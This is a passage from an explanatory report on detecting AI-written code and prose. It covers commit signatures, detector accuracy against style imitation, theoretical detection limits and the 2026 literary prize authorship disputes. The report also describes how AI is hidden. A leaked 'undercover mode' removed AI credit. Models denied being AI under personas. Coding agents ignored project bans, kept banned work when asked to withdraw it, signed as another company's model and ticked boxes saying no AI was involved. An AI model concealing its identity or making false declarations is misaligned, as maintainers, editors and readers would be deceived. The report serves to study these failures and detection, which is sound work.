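Djire also asked eight general-purpose models to judge the programs. Given a plain question, GPT-5-mini was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on which system had written the code. When Djire told it to consider names, comments and the program's purpose first, its F1 score for human code fell from at least 0.75 to at most 0.40. The test included only 18 human programs, so misclassifying one changes the false positive rate by more than five percentage points. Newer general-purpose models matched commercial detectors on prose, but none of these studies tested those models on code, so detection may already be better than these results suggest.

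### Evidence around the code

Coding agents often leave more obvious evidence outside the code. Programmers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes with a short message, and an agent may add a line to the message naming itself as co-author. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) catalogues these lines and other traces, such as configuration files, labels and branch names that begin with "codex/". In October 2025, a GitHub search found about 2.7 million commits with a co-author address belonging to Anthropic's Claude.

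A co-author line naming an agent is strong evidence when it is present. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) manually checked 500 commits identified mainly through such lines, and all 500 identifications were correct. Account names are less useful because, according to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), some agents post from generic bot accounts and others from their user's own account. That study therefore also searched for text that particular agents insert, and it found 2.83 million pull requests by agents.

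Much AI use is not disclosed in commits or pull requests. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined 19 scientific software projects. In the median mainstream project, 4.56% of pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use, compared with 0.43% in the median quantum computing project. All eight mainstream projects ask for disclosure, but only three of the 11 quantum projects do, so the difference may reflect disclosure rules as much as AI use. In one project, one maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits that disclosed AI use. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) found no co-author lines from agents in 181,555 commits by students on a prototyping course, although some students mentioned AI in their project descriptions.

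Even when an agent doesn't sign its work, the way it describes that work can reveal that it's an AI. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) compared 33,580 pull requests by five agents with 6,618 that a research dataset had labelled human. With the agents' names and signatures removed, a classifier separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description and 0.65 using only the code. Using only the title and description, it still scored 0.81 when Ghaleb limited the comparison to projects with both kinds of pull request and tested it on projects it hadn't trained on.

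Some of the agents' habits are easy to spot. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". OpenAI's Codex wrote commit messages with a median length of 35 characters, compared with 231 for Claude Code. These figures cover December 2024 to July 2025, and any of these habits could change with an update.

These signals are also easy to misread. The earlier *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) identified, with an F1 of 97.2%, which of the five agents had made a pull request, and concluded that Codex stood out for its long, multi-line commit messages. The later study showed that Codex's messages were distinctive for being short. Other agents' messages had seemed longer than they were because their signatures took up extra lines.

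These traits are better for choosing which pull requests to examine than for deciding a case. The classifier rated 10.5% of the supposedly human pull requests as more likely to come from an agent. Some of the supposedly human group did involve AI, since 5% carried an AI tool's signature or similar evidence. With those excluded, the classifier still flagged about 9%. At that rate, it would flag about 63 of the 700 contributions without AI code in the example of 1,000, instead of 7, though undisclosed AI use may explain part of the 9%.

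The operator controls all the evidence around the code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that users can turn off the agents' visible traces in configuration files. When signatures and other explicit markers were removed, Ghaleb's score for identifying Codex fell only from 0.99 to 0.98, but the score for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45. An operator can also tell an agent to describe its work in a plainer, more human style.

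A commit may lack an AI signature because the project's maintainers told agents to leave it out, not because someone wanted to deceive them. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) studied the instruction files that popular GitHub projects write for agents. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% forbid crediting AI and 3.5% require it. For pull requests, 1.9% forbid disclosure and 5.7% require it. These percentages are approximate because an AI model did the classifying.

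## How operators and agents get past the checks

An operator who wants to pass off AI work as human can disguise the text or leave out disclosures such as a declaration or co-author line. Disguising the text gets some of it past detectors, but doesn't help an author who can't produce drafts or answer questions in person. Leaving out disclosures defeats checks that look for them, but doesn't affect detectors that analyse only the prose. Some banned work also gets submitted without any intent to deceive, because coding agents rarely look up a project's rules.

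### Imitating a known author

In June 2026, Epoch AI tested how well detectors handle style imitation, which is AI output produced to resemble a particular author's writing. It collected 495 human passages of about 500 words, all written before ChatGPT's release, with five from each of 99 well-known authors. A third came from blogs and newsletters, a third from short fiction and a third from scientific papers.

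Epoch AI then had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all frontier models at the time, write two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote something new in the same style. For the second, it got only a short, plain request for a piece on the same topic. The resulting 297 imitations and 297 plain texts were matched by model and topic, so any difference in detection should come mainly from the imitation.

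| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plainly prompted AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

On average, about one imitation in eight got past the detectors. Imitations of scientific writing were by far the hardest to detect, perhaps because the genre's conventions leave less room for the habits that give AI away. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* points out that people probably use detectors most in this genre.

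Detection also depended on which model wrote the imitation. Pangram missed 20% of Gemini's imitations, including 16 of its 33 scientific passages, but only 5% of those by each of the other two models. OriginalityAI's highest miss rate was on GPT-5.5's scientific passages, where it missed 13 of 33. These groups are small, so the percentages are rough.

OriginalityAI missed the most imitations and produced all 19 false positives. Sixteen of these were in fiction, where it flagged almost one human passage in ten. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes returned a "mixed" verdict on an imitation, which Epoch AI counted as a miss because no passage was part human. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Neither detector called any human passage mixed, so in this test an editor could have investigated every mixed verdict without questioning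 any human author.

A miss rate of 1% is more useful to an agent than to a person, because an agent can submit far more work. Suppose an agent sends 20 imitated stories, one each to 20 magazines that all use Pangram, and no editor knows about the other 19. If each story has a 1% chance of passing and the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 18%. With scientific pieces and a 25% miss rate, it is over 99%.

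Epoch AI tested only one method of evasion, imitation, and used only each detector's default verdict. The results may not carry over to other methods, such as rewriting software or editing by a person. Pangram and GPTZero did about equally well against imitation, but in the Chicago audit a humanizer got far more text past GPTZero than past Pangram. The models may also have been trained on much of these well-known authors' work, so they might be worse at imitating an unpublished writer. A person who spent an hour reworking the output might get more of it past the detectors, though the result would then have mixed authorship. The passages were also short compared with a whole paper or novel, and the length of a text affects how well any detector can do.

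### The theoretical limit

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on every possible detector. The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap, measured by total variation distance (TV). TV is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

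AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the detector's performance. The curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random AI text higher than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

The proof is short. The texts that a detector flags are themselves a set, so the probabilities that an AI text and a human text fall into it can differ by at most TV:

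share of AI text caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

The share caught also can't exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that meets both conditions gives the theorem:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With a TV of 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

The first inequality is more useful to an enforcer. If a journal accepts a false positive rate of 1%, no detector can catch more than 51% of AI texts when TV is 0.5, or more than 11% when it is 0.1. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89.

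The same inequality also gives a lower bound on TV from a detector's results. Pangram caught 90% of Epoch AI's imitations and flagged no human passages, so the TV between the two was probably around 0.9 or higher. For scientific writing, where it caught 75%, the TV was probably at least about 0.75. These estimates come from small samples, but they suggest that imitation by the models of mid-2026 was still well short of the point where detection becomes hopeless. A better detector might have caught some of the imitations Pangram missed.

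The argument that detection will keep getting harder also assumes that more advanced models will imitate human text more closely. Sadasivan and colleagues call this intuitive but hard to verify, and their supporting evidence came from a toy language and from GPT-2, a model released in 2019. Text that far better models produce from plain prompts is still almost perfectly detectable, possibly because companies train their models to be helpful and clear rather than to reproduce the whole range of human writing. The theorem also covers models trained to imitate one person or group, and an operator who trained such a model might get much closer to human text.

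Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the limit is much less severe when the enforcer has more text. They treat a long document or a series of posts as n samples from one source. If the samples are independent,

TV for n samples ≈ 1 − exp(−n × I)

for large n, where I is a measure of how different the two sources are, called the Chernoff information. It is above zero unless the sources are identical, so TV approaches 1 as the samples accumulate. In their theorem, the number of samples needed to reach an AUROC of A is of the order of

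(1/TV²) × ln[1/(1 − A)]

where TV is the distance for a single sample. Halving that distance therefore means collecting about four times as much text.

For example, suppose a habit of phrasing occurs in 55% of AI sentences and 45% of human ones, and the two kinds of writing are otherwise the same. The total variation distance (TV) for one sentence is 0.1, and a detector given one sentence has an AUROC of 0.55. If it counts the habit over 100 independent sentences, its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and over 400 sentences it exceeds 0.99.

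Real sentences aren't independent, since those about the same topic tend to resemble each other. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues shows that the enforcer needs more samples in this case. The samples must also all come from the same source, so the result doesn't directly cover a paper in which AI wrote some paragraphs and a person wrote others.

The two results are compatible because the first limits what anyone can learn from a given amount of text, and the second shows how that limit rises with more text. How much an enforcer can learn therefore depends on how much text people submit. A software project may have hundreds of contributions from one account, while a poetry prize may have only 14 lines. A journal has a whole manuscript and should check all of it, not just the abstract. An operator can also keep each account's sample small by spreading an agent's work over many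 accounts.

### Hiding AI use without touching the text

The easiest way to conceal AI use is to leave it out of the declaration, as most journal authors who use AI seem to do. This defeats a disclosure rule unless the enforcer has other evidence. In software, the equivalent is to remove the line or label that names an agent.

*Agent or Human?* (2026) describes a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines of code. Its commits carried no agent's signature, and the contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion. A research dataset that treats unsigned commits as human would automatically count the pull request as human work. Its size may make a maintainer suspicious, but the available evidence doesn't establish how the contributor produced it.

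Removing an agent's signature doesn't change its writing habits, so a classifier like Ghaleb's can often still recognise its pull requests. But the identification is then statistical instead of nearly certain, and will include some false positives.

Developers can also build concealment into a tool. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The code contained an "undercover mode", which the security company Trend Micro describes as a way to stop the agent from revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's staff contribute to public projects. *Claude Code's Undercover Mode*, a blog post by finisky, reports that the mode also removed the line crediting Claude as co-author, regardless of the user's settings.

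Programmers on the forum Hacker News disagreed about the mode. Some thought it only protected company secrets. One programmer quoted instructions from the leaked code that also told the agent not to mention being an AI. If that quotation is accurate, the mode concealed AI authorship as well, whatever its purpose. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the mode publicly. The leaked code can't show how often staff used it, or whether they told maintainers about the AI in some other way.

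The same discussion shows why people with nothing to hide remove these lines. Several programmers regarded the credit as advertising for a tool, and some wanted the project's history to show which person was accountable for each change. A missing line is therefore poor evidence of bad faith, even when AI wrote the code. Others thought leaving it out was dishonest, and one wanted the label because AI code contains different kinds of mistakes and needs a different kind of review.

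Operators can also fabricate evidence of the writing process, such as drafts and notes, so records that an author supplies only after a challenge deserve less weight than records someone else kept during the writing.

### Whether a model admits to being AI

An editor who suspects an agent is answering their emails could ask. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark by UK government researchers, measured how well this works. The researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about this. Others were, for instance, questions about the speaker's life or requests for a video call.

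The researchers then gave 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions on whether to reveal being an AI, and asked them the direct questions. The share of answers that disclosed it ranged from 8% for the lowest model to 92% for the highest, Claude Haiku 4.5. The other answers included evasions and claims to be human. The wording of the question explained more of the variation than the choice of model did, so an editor who gets a vague answer may learn something by rephrasing the question.

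An operator can suppress most of these admissions. When the researchers added an instruction never to admit being AI, the best models' admission rate fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from almost 90% with no role or instruction to below 5%.

Even without such an instruction, models given a human persona disclose that they are AI much less often. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with four similar questions, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With no persona or as an "AI assistant", the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. As a neurosurgeon, financial adviser, musician or business owner, they did so in 36.2%. Some described medical school and surgical training. The questions were less direct than "Are you an AI?", so a model could avoid the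 subject without denying that it was AI.

An agent submitting a paper under a researcher's name has this kind of persona. If it admits to being an AI, the editor has strong evidence, but if it denies this or avoids the question, the editor learns very little, because a human author would answer the same way, and so would an agent following its operator's instructions. Neither study tested whether a model would admit to having written a particular document.

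### Whether coding agents follow a project's rules

An operator with no intent to deceive may also tell an agent to fix a bug in a project that bans AI code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026) tested this situation in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*. They gave four coding agents 106 bug reports and similar issues from 49 projects with written AI rules, along with a copy of each project's files, including its policy. The agents had to produce the code and a description of the change, but the researchers sent nothing to the projects.

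For projects that ban AI contributions, a run counted as compliant only if the agent declined because of the ban. For projects that require disclosure, the agent had to correctly name the company behind its model. The researchers also tried quoting the rule in a file that the agent loads automatically. Separately, when an agent broke a rule, they sent it one message identifying the rule and asking it to correct the submission.

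| Model | Declined banned work unaided | Declined with ban quoted | Withdrew when told to | Disclosed AI unaided | Disclosed with rule quoted | Disclosed after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 of 29 | 0 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 23% | 20% | 81% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 30 | 17% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 40% | 76% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 37% | 77% | 97% |

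The agents broke the rules partly because they didn't read them. When the relevant policy was in a file they had to open themselves, they opened it in only 12 of 347 unaided runs (3.5%). This explains much of the missing disclosure, since agents disclosed far more often once they saw the rule or received a correction. It doesn't explain why they violated bans, because they usually kept their contributions even after a message quoted the ban and asked them to withdraw.

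Yang and colleagues suggest that agents readily add a step to their work but resist undoing it, perhaps because their training never rewards them for stopping. They didn't test this explanation. Unaided agents also failed every time to follow rules that reserve a step for a person, such as opening the pull request, though each agent had only nine or ten usable runs.

Agents sometimes made false declarations, though nobody had told them to conceal anything. In some runs, GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro signed their work as Claude, which is made by a different company. Agents also ticked boxes confirming that no AI had been involved. An operator who doesn't read the submission can therefore make a false declaration without knowing it, so a maintainer who later discovers the AI use can't assume that the operator lied.

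The study is small, and zero refusals in 30 runs is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 12%. Newer models may also behave differently. An AI model judged many of the runs, though a random check by people found no errors in its decisions. The agents received only a request to fix an issue, so an operator who also asked them at the start to respect the project's policy might get better results, at least on disclosure.

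### What developers could enforce through defaults

Companies that make agents could prevent many of these failures. Yang and colleagues recommend that the software running the model automatically add the model's true identity to each contribution, since the software already knows which model it is running. This would end the false signatures. A check that compares each submission with the project's policy and sends the agent one correction would restore most of the missing disclosures. Getting agents to respect bans probably requires changing their training so that declining a task can count as a success.

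Specific instructions also seem to work better than general ones. When Diep told models playing a neurosurgeon to answer honestly if asked about their true nature, the rate at which they acknowledged it rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. Telling them to prioritise honesty raised the rate only to 26.2%.

Several coding agents add a credit line by default, but users can switch it off, and some explained on Hacker News why they had. A company could remove that option, but it can't stop a user from copying the finished code into a commit of their own. With an open-weight model, the operator can choose the instructions and the surrounding software, and can train the model further. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is open-weight and produced banned contributions as the closed models did, so an operator can submit large numbers of them to a project without a company's cooperation.

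Better defaults would still help with the many users who have no strong reason to hide AI use and never change a setting. If every hosted agent signed its work by default, and a maintainer already knew that one had written an unsigned contribution, the missing signature would also suggest that someone had removed it on purpose. It wouldn't help show that AI wrote the code, because human code has no such signature either.

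Yang and colleagues conclude that projects need controls outside the agent to enforce a ban. They suggest automated checks that block a change, a required human review, or a bot that closes AI-authored pull requests. The bot works only on agents that identify themselves or that the project can detect, so it would mostly shut out operators who were honest about using an agent. A human review doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the code, but it takes up maintainers' time.

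## Deciding whether a flagged author broke the rule

When a detector flags a work, someone still has to decide whether its author broke the rule. Organisers of literary prizes faced this problem repeatedly in 2026. Outsiders often posted detector scores for winning entries before the organisers had questioned the authors.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

This prize is for unpublished fiction from across the Commonwealth, and it received 7,806 entries in 2026. The literary magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners on 12 May. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a Trinidadian writer. Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI adoption, ran the story through Pangram, which labelled all of it AI. Critics also pointed to the story's parallel phrasing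 and to Nazir's enthusiasm for AI on LinkedIn.

Pangram's makers then scanned the prize's winning stories back to 2012. According to Leslie, the detector labelled them all human except one from 2025 and three from 2026, including Nazir's. Kejera (2026) points out in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that the authors had not given permission for the scan. *Granta*, which had published the regional winners every year since 2012, ended the partnership.

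The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month investigating. It discussed the writing process with every regional winner, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges, but used no detectors (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). On 22 June it said it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories", without describing what was in the drafts or explaining why Pangram had flagged three of the five stories. Eight days later it named Nazir the overall winner.

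### The Caine Prize

Days after "The Blue Fighter", by the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, won the Caine Prize in October, *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara suggesting that AI had written the story. Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026). Kundizeza replied that the story, about a father who quits the civil service and spends the family's money on exotic fish during hyperinflation, was his own and drew on his family's life. He also rejected the suggestion that it differed suspiciously from his earlier work, saying that a writer can improve a great deal in five years.

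allAfrica's *It's My Work, I Stand By It* (2026) reports that Vara also called the story "bad--maudlin and full of tired tropes". That may be fair criticism, but people write maudlin stories too, so it doesn't help an organiser decide who wrote this one.

The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October. Its interim director led interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, which first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of four Word drafts, which accounted for "up to 27 hours of writing/editing". The author and the magazine also supplied documents tracing the story's development. Kundizeza began the story in April 2025 and finished it that June, after communicating extensively with the poet who inspired it.

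On 11 November the trustees upheld the award and declared the matter closed. The review had "found no evidence" that generative AI produced the story. This conclusion is weaker than the Commonwealth Foundation's, and it better describes what such a review can establish.

*The Atlantic* stood by its position. It told NPR that Pangram had scored all 25 previous winners as entirely human, so it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that the detector was right (*A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award*, 2026). Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believed the score.

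### One case still open, and one that went against the author

Two of CBC's 2026 prizes are also in dispute. The short story prize went to Larah Luna's "A Season of Crows", and the poetry prize to Adam Keith Johnston's "The Hydrangea". After a tip from a reader, the literary newsletter *Discordia Review* tested both and reported that Pangram labelled them entirely AI-generated. OriginalityAI's makers then published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem, according to Trace & Address. None of these percentages is the probability that the writer used AI, because none takes into account the base rate of AI use.

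Both winners say they wrote the entries themselves, and both had signed a waiver confirming they had used no AI tools. CityNews Vancouver's *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December, CBC would not say whether it was reviewing the entries. Its spokesperson pointed to the ban on AI-generated text and the waiver, and said at least five established writers read each shortlisted work. CBC has also said it trusts the waivers and its three levels of judging, according to Trace & Address.

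The dispute over Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ended differently. The Académie Goncourt dropped the book in September over both AI allegations and separate plagiarism claims. Orélien denied using AI and said he had begun the book in 2017 (Glorieux-Stryckman, 2026, *How AI allegations led Quebec author from prestigious awards*). His Quebec publisher, Boréal, helped him collect evidence of how he had written it, but he gave up the attempt in mid-October (Glorieux, 2026, *Allégations d'IA*).

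A few days later Boréal dropped Orélien. According to La Télé's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l’IA dans son roman, selon son éditeur* (2026), Boréal said new evidence indicated that he had used AI in writing the novel, despite his repeated assurances. An outside review had reportedly found traces of AI in the metadata of his working documents, but *Award-Winning AI Literature* notes that Boréal still didn't know how much AI had contributed.

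### How often a flag would be right

Suppose an organiser runs a detector on all 7,800 stories entered in a contest the size of the Commonwealth's. If AI wrote 5% of them, there are 390 AI stories and 7,410 human ones.

Pangram's results in Epoch AI's imitation test give a starting point. It caught 90% of the imitations and flagged none of the 495 human passages. But a detector can have a real error rate and still make no errors in 495 tries. If its false positive rate is r, the chance of that is

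(1 − r)^495

which falls to 5% when r is just over 0.6%. This is the upper 95% bound. At any higher rate, the test would very probably have turned up at least one error.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% | 351 | 45 | 89% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 351 | fewer than 1 | 99.8% |
| 82% | 3.8% | 320 | 284 | 53% |

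The last row uses OriginalityAI's results from the same test, in which it flagged 19 of the 495 human passages. If an organiser disqualified everyone the detector flagged, nearly half of those disqualifications would be wrong.

The first two rows could describe the same detector. The difference between 45 wrongly accused writers and fewer than one comes entirely from uncertainty about its false positive rate. The larger test by Desai and colleagues, in which Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts, suggests a rate of at most about 0.03%, or about two wrong flags in this contest. But the contest entries are all fiction, and only 165 of Epoch AI's human passages were. Based on those passages alone, the upper bound is 1.8%, which would mean up to about 133 wrong flags. An organiser therefore has to decide which test texts are most like the entries.

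The 5% share of AI entries is also a guess. If AI wrote only 1% of the entries, the detector in the first row would produce about 70 correct flags and 47 wrong ones. The calculation also assumes that every AI entry imitates a particular author. AI text that doesn't is easier to catch, so the number of correct flags could be higher. The calculation also treats each story as wholly human or wholly AI, although a prize may have to judge a story that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

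### Scanning only the winners

Nobody has published a scan of all 7,806 Commonwealth entries. The accusers scanned winners, and AI-written stories could be more or less common among winners than among all entries, depending on whether judges like AI prose.

If people wrote all five regional winners, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.6% and independent errors would flag at least one of them in about 3% of contests, and three or more in about two contests per million. Independent errors therefore don't plausibly explain the three flags in 2026. Either AI contributed to at least one of the flagged stories, or the stories had something in common that caused Pangram to flag them wrongly, such as a style the judges favoured.

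Pangram flagged none of the stories that won the prize between 2012 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release. There were about 55 of these, at five a year. If Pangram regularly mislabeled this kind of story as AI-written, it should have flagged some of them. I give this more weight than any general benchmark because these stories are much more similar to the disputed ones.

Caution is warranted because Pangram's developers may have trained it on the old winners, which have been public for years, and because writers' styles may have changed now that they read so much AI prose.

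Checking a long list of winners also gives a detector more chances to make a mistake. At a false positive rate of 0.6%, it would flag at least one of 75 human stories about 36% of the time. A single flag from such a search is therefore weaker evidence than a flag on a story chosen in advance. Four flags, all on stories from the last two years, are much harder to explain as false positives.

Pangram flagged none of 25 earlier Caine Prize winners, but that result alone is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 11% on stories of this kind. The CBC figures are even weaker evidence. OriginalityAI's chief executive told CityNews Vancouver that Luna's story was the only one of 35 CBC stories that the detector classified as likely AI. At the 3.8% error rate from Epoch AI's test, the detector would have about a 75% chance of flagging at least one of 35 human-written stories. Pangram also flagged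 Luna's story, and its flag is stronger evidence than OriginalityAI's.

### Whether organisers are avoiding the test

People who trust detectors complain that prize organizers refused to look at the best evidence available, and they have a point about the Commonwealth Foundation. It objected to detectors over consent and ownership of unpublished work, but *Granta* had already published the five winning stories and strangers had scanned them. Farook even calls detectors "useful indicators". The foundation could have treated Pangram's result as a lead and still based its decision on other evidence.

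The Caine trustees said that detectors alone are not a reliable basis for determining authorship. That is a good reason not to take a prize away over a score, but it doesn't explain why the detector flagged the story. Running the same detector on things the author wrote before ChatGPT existed would have been easy and might have helped. If it flagged those too, the author's natural style would be the likely cause. If it didn't, the flag on the new story would be somewhat stronger evidence of AI use, though a style can change.

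Critics of detection also argue, reasonably, that a false positive rate is only an average over many texts. A detector with a rate of 0.01% may still be wrong every time about a writer whose style is very unlike the test texts. A rate that low does mean that such writers must be rare among those tested, so the objection is most persuasive when the accused writer comes from a group that the test barely covered.

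### What drafts can and can't exclude

Word stores when someone created a file, when they last saved it and roughly how long they had it open for editing, but not where the words came from. A writer could spend 27 hours retyping a chatbot's story from another screen and revising it, and the four files might look much the same as those of someone who invented every sentence.

Records held by other people are harder to fake, and the Caine review had documents from *The Shallow Tales Review*. But a magazine can confirm only what it received and when, and the poet only what they discussed.

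Traces of an AI tool in metadata, like those reportedly found in Orélien's files, are direct evidence that someone used the tool, but their absence rules out only careless use of AI.

Drafts are stronger evidence of honest authorship when fewer people who used AI could produce them. The first row of the table has 351 correct flags and 45 wrong ones, so the odds that AI wrote a flagged story are about 8 to 1. Suppose that 60% of honest writers could supply a convincing set of drafts. If 20% of those who used AI could too, an honest writer is three times as likely to be able to supply them. An author who does so lowers the odds to about 2.6 to 1, or a 72% probability that AI wrote the story. If only 2% of those who used AI could do so, the probability falls to 21%.

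But with a false positive rate of 0.01%, the odds after a flag are about 470 to 1, and even the more persuasive drafts only lower the probability to 94%. The percentages for drafts are invented, so these figures aren't estimates for Nazir, Kundizeza or anyone else. But the calculation helps explain why *The Atlantic* and the Caine trustees could reasonably disagree. Someone who accepts the lowest error rate will need extraordinary drafts to be persuaded otherwise, while someone who doubts that rate, or thinks drafts are hard to fake, could be persuaded by much less.

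### Who gets accused

NPR reported that all the authors accused in the year's main scandals were nonwhite, and many were Black. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that this is racism. Accusations could fall unevenly in two ways, which need different remedies.

The detector could make more mistakes on some writers' work. Older detectors did so with second-language writers, but Pangram has made almost no such mistakes on essays by English learners. That result may not apply to a Trinidadian or Zimbabwean novelist who has spoken English since childhood and uses local speech patterns on purpose. Sutherland's story "Descend" won the Commonwealth prize in 2025, and Pangram gave it a score of 88%. She also denies using AI, and her publisher suggested that the technology may be biased against "culturally specific" voices. Testing for such bias would require a large set of older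 literary fiction from Africa and the Caribbean.

People could also test some groups of writers more than others. If two groups use AI equally often and a detector is equally accurate on both, scanning one group's stories ten times as often will lead to about ten times as many accusations against that group, both true and false. Scanning every past Caine Prize winner doesn't correct this, because the prize is only for African writing. It would be fairer to scan the winners of many comparable prizes and publish all the results.

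Human readers can introduce bias before anyone runs a detector. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* argues that critics of Nazir's story often lumped genuine signs of AI together with phrases that were just unfamiliar to them. If people choose which stories to test on that basis, writers whose phrasing is unfamiliar to them are the ones who have to defend themselves. This doesn't show that any particular flag is wrong, but it is a good reason for prizes to apply the same checks to every finalist.

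### A defensible procedure

David Gaertner, the literature scholar who writes Trace & Address, told CityNews Vancouver that prizes must spell out what evidence a writer can offer, who weighs it and who decides when the matter is closed. The 2026 cases suggest how a prize might do this.

An organiser could do most of the checking before announcing a winner, by asking every shortlisted writer for drafts and a short conversation about the work. Because everyone on the shortlist would be asked, the request wouldn't amount to an accusation. This is practical for 25 finalists but not for 7,800 entrants. At ten hours a case, investigating the 396 stories flagged in the first row of the table would take nearly 4,000 hours.

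If a specific suspicion remains, the organiser should privately tell the writer which rule is at issue, which passages are in question, and the detector's name, version and full result. Privacy matters because even a false accusation does damage. Trace & Address describes sixteen experiments, with more than 27,000 readers, in which people rated the same poems and stories lower when told that a machine had written them. An organiser can't stop outsiders from posting detector scores, but it can avoid repeating them while it investigates.

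The rules should state the standard of proof from the start. Civil courts often require a claim to be more likely true than not. A flag from the detector in the last row of the table would just meet that standard, with a 53% chance that the flagged writer broke the rule, but disqualifying everyone it flagged would remove 284 innocent writers. Disqualification should therefore require something closer to clear and convincing evidence, including at least one piece that doesn't come from analysing the text. That piece could be files showing AI output, contradictory accounts of the writing or an admission. A second detector wouldn't count, since both may misread the same style.

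The people who weigh the evidence should have no stake in the outcome. A prize has an interest in clearing its winner, and sometimes in dropping one quickly to end bad publicity. The Caine Prize hired an outside investigator to examine the metadata, but its own director led the review and its trustees made the decision. Judges can explain why they admired a story, but that isn't evidence of who wrote it, and their own writing may be flagged too. In the Commonwealth dispute, Pangram labelled one judge's published description of Nazir's story "AI-assisted", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026).

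The writer must be able to see all this evidence and answer it, ideally in a live conversation about choices in the text. The panel's questions should have limits. Johnston explained his poem by describing his grief for his mother, and Gaertner objected that people were asking him to put his private life on display. Missing drafts shouldn't count as proof of guilt unless the rules told entrants to keep them.

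Besides "broke the rule" and "did not", a panel also needs a third verdict for cases the evidence doesn't settle. The award would then stand, but the organiser wouldn't have to claim more certainty than it has. Any penalty should fall only on the person responsible. By contrast, *Award-Winning AI Literature* records that in 2024 a poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore recalled its entire list of eight winners after concluding that AI had generated three of the entries.

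Finally, the writer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. If an institution's own process fails, a court may overturn the result. In early 2026, a New York state court set aside Adelphi University's finding that a student had used AI to write an essay. The university had relied largely on a detector, and the court ruled that the finding lacked a valid basis and ordered the university to clear the student's record. Courts reviewing such decisions generally consider whether the institution had rational grounds and followed its own rules, rather than who wrote the essay. A prizewinner would have a different legal claim, probably based on the contest's terms, but an organiser with a published procedure and written reasons would be much better placed to defend its decision.

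A fair hearing protects wrongly flagged honest writers more reliably than it stops a careful cheat from winning a prize. It works best on people who have something to lose by lying and who can be questioned in person. An operator with convincing drafts, a rehearsed account of them and no public reputation might well pass.

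## Photography and visual art contests: asking for originals

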